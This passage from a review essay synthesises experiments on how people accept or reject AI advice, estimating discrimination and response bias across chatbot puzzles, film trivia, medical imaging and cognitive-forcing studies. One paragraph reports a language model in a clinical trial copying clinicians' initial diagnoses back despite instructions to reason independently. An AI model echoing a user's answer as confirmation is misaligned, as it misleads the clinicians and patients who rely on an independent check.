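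Discrimination was also weak in studies that gave people a fair chance. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues that produced the book and beer review datasets passes Hullman and colleagues' test. On the book reviews, people working alone were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Berger and colleagues found that people there had almost no general bias for or against the advice, so stubbornness did not hold them back. They would have needed much better discrimination to match a procedure that left disagreements to a second person. Bansal and colleagues also ran the law-school test that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, where people again lost most by following the AI on the wrong questions.

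Hullman and colleagues did not examine most of the ten datasets, and the hotel-review study passed only in part. The pooled d′ of 0.43 therefore describes how people performed with the information they had. People who know more about when an AI fails might do better.

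## When do people accept wrong machine answers wholesale?

People who ask a chatbot before they have settled on an answer adopt most of what it tells them, whether it is right or wrong. When people have already given an answer and an AI contradicts it, they usually keep their own, as Berger and colleagues found in the ten datasets they pooled.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

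A control group of 121 people worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT (the older GPT-4o model) on the same screen and could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its faulty ones. Their accuracy on all the puzzles, including those they solved without asking, depended heavily on which kind of answer was on offer:

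| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8 per cent |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0 per cent |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5 per cent |

People did worse with a faulty chatbot than with none. But a faulty chatbot lowered scores less than a correct one raised them, so people whose chatbot was wrong about half the time still got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, more than the control group. Many of the wrong answers did no harm because people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

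Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent. Those who happened to receive more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, and participants were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

Shaw and Nave describe a form of wholesale deference they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a particular task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem.

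The experiments recorded what people answered, though, not how hard they thought first. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender whenever someone follows a faulty answer, and as offloading when someone overrides it with the right one. By that rule, 73 per cent of the cases across this experiment and two later ones were surrender and 20 per cent were offloading. In the other 7 per cent, people rejected the faulty answer but gave a different wrong one.

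Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. This probably happened often, because the control group got more than half of the puzzles wrong and the faulty chatbot gave the intuitive wrong answer to each one. The 79.8 per cent therefore measures how often people gave a wrong answer after asking the chatbot, and overstates how often they accepted one against their own judgment.

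### "I don't know"

In most advice experiments, people have to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, someone who trusts neither the machine nor their own guess can hold off. Holding off protects people from bad advice even when they can't say what is wrong with it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still hold off when an AI offers them an answer.

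In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually make something up.

In the first experiment, participants queried the model live, and about a tenth of the requests failed. For the later experiments, the researchers stored three of the model's answers to each question and showed each participant one at random. One question was which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix stories. The model's three answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the scoring key lists a sea monster or a griffin. Seeing all three answers might have made participants suspicious, but each participant saw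 only one.

The later experiments paid some participants for accuracy. Among those with no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer was:

| Experiment | How the AI's answer reached participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1b | On request, from storage | 44 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 | On request, from storage | 17 per cent | 1 per cent |
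| 3 | On request, from storage | 32 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 4 | Automatically | 35 per cent | 1 per cent |

People in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence after each question, which may have encouraged them to guess. That would explain the low figure of 17 per cent. Average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, yet people with AI got only 10 per cent of the questions right, compared with 28 per cent for those without.

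In Experiment 4, participants did not choose whether to see the advice, much like users of a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. The effect therefore can't be due to who asks for help or what they ask about. Out of every 100 questions, people without AI declined to answer 35, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. People who saw the AI's answers declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. The advice therefore replaced correct answers on about 20 of every 100 questions, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

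Someone who copied all the advice would score between 6 and 11 per cent, so a score of 7 per cent is roughly what copying everything would produce. Of the 18 stored answers, one fits the scoring key because it says that the turtle is green. A second might fit, since it describes white football shirts with blue trim and the key accepts "white".

Some of these people may have copied the answers without much conviction. The researchers counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer, so participants who passed on the AI's suggestion with a question mark were not counted as holding back. But the confidence ratings in the second experiment suggest that most people who gave an answer believed it.

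### Comparing the two kinds of experiment

The formulas used for people who disagreed with an AI also apply to people who consulted one. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the two follow rates have z-values of 1.45 and 0.83, so discrimination (d′) is about 0.62 and response bias (c) is about −1.14. The table also includes the control groups from their two later experiments. These groups had no time pressure and were not paid for accuracy.

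*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right on 75 per cent of trials. Participants rejected correct advice on 20.8 per cent of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7 per cent, so they followed about 72 per cent of the correct advice and 61 per cent of the incorrect advice.

| Data | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
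| Ten datasets, disagreements only | 34 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7 per cent | 79.8 per cent | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment (control group) | 80.3 per cent | 74.6 per cent | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment (control group) | 87.6 per cent | 80.0 per cent | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 72 per cent | 61 per cent | 0.31 | −0.44 |

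Discrimination is weak in every row, but how readily people accept advice varies, from a clear reluctance in the ten datasets to an even stronger willingness among the chatbot's users. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the same pattern within a single experiment, where changing how the AI presented its advice altered how often people followed it but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

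The rows are not strictly comparable. Those from the ten datasets cover only cases where the AI contradicted a person's own answer. The chatbot experiments cover only questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and they recorded no first answer, so some people who "followed" the chatbot already agreed with it. People who consulted it may also have been less sure of themselves or more trusting of AI than those who didn't.

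The first experiment randomized when the chatbot was wrong, which allows a rough correction for people who already agreed with the wrong answer. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people asked the chatbot about only 52.8 per cent of them. If it affected only those puzzles, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 points. People overrode faulty answers 20 per cent of the time, so they got at most 20 of every 100 such puzzles right. Adding back the 27 points, they would have got at most 47 right without the chatbot. Faulty answers therefore led them to get wrong at least 57 per cent of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

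When the chatbot was right, the same calculation shows that people's accuracy rose by about 46 points, from 46 to 93 per cent. By following its advice, they avoided about 86 per cent of the mistakes they would otherwise have made.

On these estimates, people who would have been right alone followed a faulty chatbot nearly three times as often as people in the ten datasets followed wrong advice. With rates of 86 and 57 per cent, d′ is about 0.9 and c about −0.6. After the correction, the chatbot's users look somewhat better at screening advice, but still poor at it. Their bias towards accepting advice is still about as strong as the bias towards rejecting it in the ten datasets.

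One possible reason is that the chatbot's users had not committed to an answer. People who have already classified a skin lesion have a judgment to defend, unlike people who turn to a chatbot with a half-read puzzle. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and form of advice. ChatGPT answered in fluent sentences with a rationale, whereas in many of the ten datasets people saw only a label or a probability. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences matters most.

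### Were participants wrong to trust the machine?

In an interview with The Capitol Forum, a business news service (*Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026), Shaw explained that participants knew only that ChatGPT was available and they could use it however they wanted. They did not know the experimenters were controlling its answers. The experimenters did not warn them that it was unreliable, and in the first experiment did not tell them afterwards which of their answers were wrong. A person who has found ChatGPT useful for months has good reason to expect it to solve a short puzzle correctly.

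Following a machine that is usually more accurate than the person would be sensible even if it sometimes failed. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. The hotel reviews in the ten datasets are a clear case, since people judging them without help were right only 51 per cent of the time and the AI was far more accurate. Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have done much better on these reviews just by taking more of the AI's advice.

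By this standard, the chatbot's users were not especially credulous. If following a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a c of −1.14 is about right for people with a d′ of 0.62 using a machine that is wrong about a third of the time. The corrected figures give a similar result. Anyone who expected ChatGPT to be wrong less than a third of the time had reason to accept even more of its answers.

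Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, extend the argument to people who know exactly how accurate the machine is. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out. A right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working the problem out takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the expected values are:

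accept: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI) β

solve: P_H γ − (1 − P_H) β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and avoiding the effort of thinking is worth 0.2 points. Avoiding that effort is then worth giving up as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a person who would be right 85 per cent of the time should accept the answer of a machine that is right only 76 per cent of the time. When little depends on the answer, as in an experiment with no payment for accuracy, the same effort offsets a larger gap in accuracy, and it makes sense to defer to even less accurate machines.

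Marcoccia and colleagues reject this kind of defence for their own experiments, arguing that because the AI was nearly always wrong, participants who stopped saying "I don't know" could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. With no penalty for a wrong answer, they had nothing to lose by repeating a suggestion that might be right. The experiments therefore show that people defer to bad advice, but not that they were foolish to do so. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

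The researchers also put the questions to three leading chatbots of July 2026. The chatbots often answered correctly, but all three were wrong about which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota Aygo, but ChatGPT-5.5 answered that she drives a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a Toyota Auris. A user who had checked one of these chatbots on several of the other questions would have had good reason to trust it on this one.

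The defence is weaker for the puzzles, which were easy to check, as Shaw points out in the interview. To reject 10 cents as the price of the ball, a person only has to add two numbers. Holstein's model includes only two options, accepting an answer or solving the problem from scratch. Checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding one, so people who valued a correct answer at all should probably have checked more often than they did. This doesn't apply to the film questions, because a participant who had never seen *Momo* could not check the turtle answer by thinking harder.

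Participants in the film experiments also never learned which model had produced the answers, so they must have relied on the reputation of AI in general. Shaw describes how this could go wrong outside the laboratory. Someone who finds that an AI writes good code might come to trust it and then rely on it for mental health questions, without realising that its accuracy there may be quite different.

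*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes "AI Preemptionism", the view that users should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority as a pre-emptive reason for belief, which replaces their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The rule applies only to a system that people recognise as an authority within a particular domain and at a particular time. A system with a long record of correct diagnoses might qualify, but an unnamed model answering film trivia probably would not. Lange notes that non-experts may be unable to follow the reasoning of such authorities even when they are highly reliable.

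### What this defence concedes

If it is reasonable to defer to a usually accurate machine, then reasonable people will act on most of its mistakes. Under this defence, the participants are not to blame, but we can no longer assume that users examine the answers and stop the bad ones, which is the main assumption behind the filtering claim. A user who follows the pre-emptive rule does not keep an independent view to compare with the machine's.

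Raising the stakes does not fully restore the user's check on wrong answers. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, the effort term shrinks towards zero as more depends on the decision, so a careful person will think about an important question for themselves. But they will still go with whoever is more likely to be right, so a user who knows that an oracle is more accurate on every question will accept all its answers, including the wrong ones.

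Suppose an oracle is wrong once in 100 answers, and its users follow wrong answers as often as people did in the first puzzle experiment. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and users act on about 80 of them. They may still make far fewer mistakes than they would have made alone, but the improvement comes from the oracle's accuracy, and the users' judgment removes only about 20 errors.

Low error rates also make it harder to justify caution. If one answer in 100 is wrong, a neutral threshold (a c of 0) is best only when acting on a wrong answer is 99 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, compared with nine times when one in ten is wrong. A lethal drug recommendation could easily be that harmful, but the user would first have to recognise that it needed more caution than the thousands of harmless answers. Even at the neutral threshold, a user with a d′ of 0.62 would follow about 38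 per cent of the wrong answers and reject the same share of the right ones.

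## What predicts whether a person discounts advice or defers to it?

People tended to discount machine advice in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but tended to defer to it in the chatbot experiments. Explaining the difference requires studies that vary one factor at a time.

Several experiments report how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice. These two rates are enough to estimate whether a condition changes discrimination (d′), response bias (c) or both. People can reject more incorrect advice without also rejecting more correct advice only if d′ increases.

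### Answering before or after seeing the advice

People who have already given an answer have a judgment to defend, so they might be harder to sway. Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 people who predicted whether offenders would be rearrested within three years of release. For 25 of the offenders, participants had help from a statistical model that was right about two-thirds of the time. About half saw the model's risk estimate together with the offender's profile. The others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the estimate.

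People who answered before seeing the model's estimate were not more resistant to it. Their final risk estimates differed from the model's by 13.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.1 points for people who saw the model's estimate from the start. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, both groups disagreed with the model 34.6 per cent of the time and were right in about 57 per cent of cases. The participants may have been unusually careful, because the researchers excluded about 900 others who failed an attention check.

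Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that both groups used the advice equally well. They therefore suggested reconsidering the conclusion that the order made no difference.

The timing of advice did matter in an experiment with professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged the findings it classified as present. Eleven of the radiologists saw the flags along with the X-ray, and they reported 71 per cent of the flagged findings. The other eight saw the flags only after recording a provisional diagnosis, and they reported 65 per cent. These eight revised only about 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's output, although the AI was more accurate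 than they were.

Asking people for their own answer first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must stop and think before they accept its advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

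When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 per cent of the people who were immediately shown its suggestion agreed with it, compared with 48 per cent of those in the forcing conditions. The three forms of forcing did not differ detectably, so any pause for thought may help, not only committing to an answer. Forcing removed only part of the harm. On these meals, people identified the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time without AI, 27 per cent with forcing and 8 per cent when they were immediately shown the suggestion.

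Across all the meals, people were right 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, they must have agreed with about 67 per cent of its correct suggestions with forcing and 72 per cent without. Forcing led to fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong, but people agreed with it less often when it was right, which nearly cancelled the gain.

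The table compares the two experiments. The X-ray figures cover only findings that radiologists usually agree on, because the right answer is most certain for those.

| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Immediately | 72 per cent | 64 per cent | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Meals | With cognitive forcing | 67 per cent | 48 per cent | 0.49 | −0.19 |
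| X-rays | Immediately | 96 per cent | 38 per cent | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| X-rays | After answering | 94 per cent | 34 per cent | 1.97 | −0.57 |

The radiologists' discrimination was about the same whether or not they answered first, and answering first only made them less ready to agree with the AI. Their d′ is high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, which made it easy to agree with a correct AI. In the meal study, forcing seems to have also improved discrimination, though from a very low level. The meal values are rough because participants chose from about ten ingredients, while the formulas assume two options.

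Forcing does not always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forms of it did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The three forms were least effective for people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it mattered if a language model or the clinician assessed a case first. The trial had 70 clinicians. After both assessments, the model wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the model went first and 82 per cent when they went first, compared with 75 per cent using their normal resources. These are overall scores, so they do not show how many of the model's mistakes the clinicians caught.

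The trial did reveal a problem with clinicians answering first. The Brighter Side of News, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports a later analysis of 58 cases. When the model went second, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. The model apparently copied from the clinician, despite instructions to reason independently. A user who tells a chatbot their first answer may therefore get their own mistake back as confirmation. Users can avoid this by committing to an answer without showing it to the chatbot.

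Whether people answer before seeing the advice probably explains only part of the gap between the ten datasets and the chatbot experiments. The effects of order in these studies are modest, and in the re-arrest experiment, people who answered first ended up slightly closer to the model's prediction.

### How hard the question is

On a hard question people know less that they could use to check the advice, so their discrimination should fall even if their attitude to advice stays the same. Suppose someone ignores all advice on questions with two options, and is right with probability p. They will agree with a share p of the correct advice and 1 − p of the incorrect advice, so:

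d′ = z(p) − z(1 − p) = 2z(p)

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a d′ of 2.56 without looking at the advice, while someone who is right 55 per cent of the time has a d′ of 0.25.

People also accept advice more readily on hard questions, as Gino and Moore found with human advisors. The veterinary radiologists showed a similar pattern with the AI. On findings that radiologists often disagree about, those who saw the AI's flags immediately reported 73 per cent of the flagged findings, compared with 64 per cent for those who gave their own answer first. On other findings, the order made almost no difference. Fogliato and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

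Advice can also be hard to check even when the question looks simple. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an answer is harder to confirm independently.

The radiologists seem to have been more careful when a mistake could endanger the animal. Those who saw the flags immediately reported 76 per cent of non-critical flagged findings, while those who answered before seeing them reported 65 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. But even on critical findings with a clear right answer, seeing the flags immediately made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was wrong.

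### Expertise

An expert has more knowledge to check advice against. The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

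| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The very experienced radiologists were better at telling which suggestions were wrong. They did not avoid errors just by taking less advice, because all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. The scale has more than two ratings, so a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still be wrong. If every wrong rating copied the suggestion, d′ is about 0 for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.8 for the very experienced ones. Those values are minimums, because some of the wrong ratings were probably the radiologists' own. On the same assumption, c rises from −0.84 to −0.52, so experience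 may also make radiologists less ready to accept suggestions.

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, so experience did not protect them well. But the test was severe, because the system made no errors at first and was then wrong 30 per cent of the time. The results do not measure how many errors get past radiologists in an ordinary clinic.

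*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists in other medical studies also agree with incorrect AI advice more often than senior staff and specialists do.

However, some experts reject most advice, good or bad. The national security professionals in the experiment by Logg and colleagues did this, as did the radiologists who read knee scans for Campagner and colleagues.

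Recent trials in which physicians used language models are also consistent with reluctance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so the physicians who had it must have rejected many of its good suggestions or not asked for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

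Doctors may also stay independent of a language model in their ordinary work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. They did little better than chance, which suggests that doctors had not copied the assessments wholesale. But the test could have missed occasional copying, and doctors who agreed with the chatbot would have written much the same notes anyway.

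None of these results measures discrimination. A trial with planted errors could do so if it also recorded how often physicians reject correct suggestions.

### Trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

Shaw and Nave measured several traits in people who solved puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, each standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a faulty answer by 3.47. Participants followed about 80 per cent of faulty answers overall. If a person with average trust followed them at that rate, a person one standard deviation above average would follow about 93 per cent, and a person one standard deviation below would follow about 53 per cent.

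Trust seems mainly to make people more willing to accept advice. In the second experiment, people with more trust were more likely to follow the chatbot in general, not just when it was wrong. Trust may also be associated with being worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In the experiment with the meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more agreed with more of its wrong suggestions but not with detectably more of its correct ones. Pearson and colleagues similarly found that people with favourable attitudes to AI had a lower d′.

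Shaw and Nave's participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so we can't conclude that trust caused them to follow bad advice. Following the chatbot several times, without learning which answers were wrong, may have made them trust it more.

Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had the opposite association. Each standard deviation increase in score on a two-minute test multiplied the odds of following a faulty answer by 0.23, which would lower the rate from 80 per cent to about 48 per cent. In the second experiment, however, intelligence did not predict how often people followed the chatbot overall. The two results are compatible if more intelligent people discriminate better, following fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. Across all three experiments, people with higher scores were more likely to replace a faulty answer with the right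 one. They were probably better at the puzzles anyway, so it is unclear whether intelligence would help as much on questions of fact.

Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often and did better on puzzles where it was set to give wrong answers. But those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, so much of the group's advantage may have come from consulting it less often.

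Working habits may matter too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which 77 people took quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task and paste whole paragraphs of its output. Some accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. People who relied on it less made sure they understood the task first, so they had something to compare the output with.

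### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second and third experiments, Shaw and Nave changed the conditions under which people used the chatbot. In the second, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| Condition | Correct answers followed | Faulty answers followed | d′ | c |
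|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3 per cent | 74.6 per cent | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4 per cent | 72.3 per cent | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6 per cent | 80.0 per cent | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2 per cent | 57.7 per cent | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Participants in a hurry accepted less advice, following slightly fewer faulty answers and noticeably fewer correct ones. They were no better than chance at telling correct answers from faulty ones, although the drop in discrimination from 0.19 could itself be due to chance.

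When people worked without the chatbot, time pressure lowered their accuracy on the puzzles from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. So those who rejected a faulty answer often failed to find the right one. Under time pressure, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot gave the right answer in 6.2 per cent of cases and a different wrong answer in 13.8 per cent. Some of those wrong answers may have been cases where people ran out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as errors.

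Paying people and giving them feedback together did more than anything else in these experiments to help them tell correct answers from faulty ones, raising their sensitivity (d′) from 0.31 to 1.22. They rejected more than twice as many faulty answers and also followed more correct ones, so they had not just become suspicious of the chatbot. But they still followed more than half of the faulty answers.

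Payment and feedback probably improved participants' own puzzle-solving as well as their screening. Participants who received them got 64.2 per cent of puzzles right without the chatbot, compared with 42.4 per cent for the others, so they may have rejected more faulty answers because they had worked out more of the right ones themselves.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from feedback, because participants received either both or neither. Feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, which by itself can make people less willing to rely on a machine.

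Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback, using film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". In the third experiment, people with access to AI responded as follows:

| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
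| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Questions answered correctly | 11 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Questions declined | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |

Payment made people a little more cautious, but they would have earned more by declining every question. They got 16 per cent right and about 76 per cent wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People with the same payments but no AI got 27 per cent right and declined 41 per cent, so they lost only about 3 cents.

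In the fourth experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent. Participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so some must have overridden it. Payment did not affect accuracy among people without AI, which suggests that it encouraged people with AI to use what they already knew instead of copying. But almost all the advice was wrong, so people who became suspicious of every answer would have produced the same results. These experiments therefore can't show whether payment helps people tell good advice from bad.

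### Conversational style and expressed certainty

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found a chatbot's false health information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each of the 477 participants put one question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant, and it gave them false information, for example that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

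This suggests that a friendly style makes people more willing to accept advice. But the participants rated credibility rather than making a medical decision, and every answer was false. If style makes true answers more credible by the same amount, people will be just as able to tell true answers from false ones, as they were when presentation changed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

Unlike a confident, chatty style, expressing doubt makes people rely less on advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Whether this improves screening depends on whether the model expresses doubt mainly about answers that are wrong.

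Suppose people follow 90 per cent of plain answers and 60 per cent of hedged ones, and don't assess the answers in any other way. If the machine hedges half of its answers at random, people follow 75 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones, so d′ is 0. If it hedges 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones, people follow 66 per cent of the wrong answers and 84 per cent of the right ones, so d′ is about 0.58. All of that discrimination comes from the machine hedging its wrong answers more often than its right ones. People still follow 90 per cent of the wrong answers it doesn't hedge.

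The way a machine's error rate is described also affects whether people defer to it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of fictional tissue samples with an AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. Some read that it was 20 per cent wrong and others that it was 80 per cent correct. Those who read about the errors followed fewer incorrect suggestions. In another of their experiments, people who received a general warning about errors still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without it.

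Like any track record, an overall error rate should mainly change how readily people accept advice. It might also help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice by prompting them to look at the images more carefully. The samples had clear classification rules and the AI's errors were noticeable, so looking carefully could help people catch them. It would help much less with errors that users lacked the knowledge to see.

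### How strong the evidence is for each predictor

These ratings reflect the number and size of the experiments, whether their results agree, and whether the experiments measured responses to both correct and incorrect advice.

| Predictor | Direction | What it appears to change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Usually less deference, but slightly more in the re-arrest experiment | Mainly readiness to accept | Moderate, with mixed results |
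| Other cognitive forcing | Less wrong advice followed, and perhaps slightly less correct advice | Readiness, and possibly discrimination | Moderate, but it failed in psychiatric decisions |
| Harder questions | More deference | Both | Moderate for readiness, mostly theoretical for discrimination |
| Expertise | Less wrong advice followed, and sometimes less advice of any kind | Both | Moderate, mainly from medical images |
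| Trust in AI | More deference | Mainly readiness | Strong association, but the cause is unclear |
| Fluid intelligence | Fewer faulty answers followed | Mainly discrimination | Moderate, from reasoning puzzles only |
| Need for cognition | Less use of the chatbot | Whether people ask at all | Moderate for use, weak for screening |
| Time pressure | No clear change in deference, but more mistakes | Neither, as far as one experiment can show | Weak |
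| Payment with immediate feedback | Fewer faulty and more correct answers followed | Mainly discrimination | Moderate, from one experiment that combined the two |
| Payment alone | Slightly less deference | Readiness, with discrimination untested | Strong for a small effect, from three experiments |
| Conversational style | False information seems more credible | Probably readiness | Weak, since people only rated credibility |
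| Expressed uncertainty | Less reliance | Readiness, and discrimination if the doubt falls on wrong answers | Weak to moderate |
| Emphasis on the error rate | Less wrong advice followed | Probably readiness | Moderate, from simple image tasks |

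## What helps people screen machine advice better?

People usually do better with an AI's help than without it, but not as well as the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI scored about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but about 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone.

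Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is a demanding test of screening. If a person settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, however weighted, the resulting accuracy would on average fall between the person's own and the AI's. To beat both, the person has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

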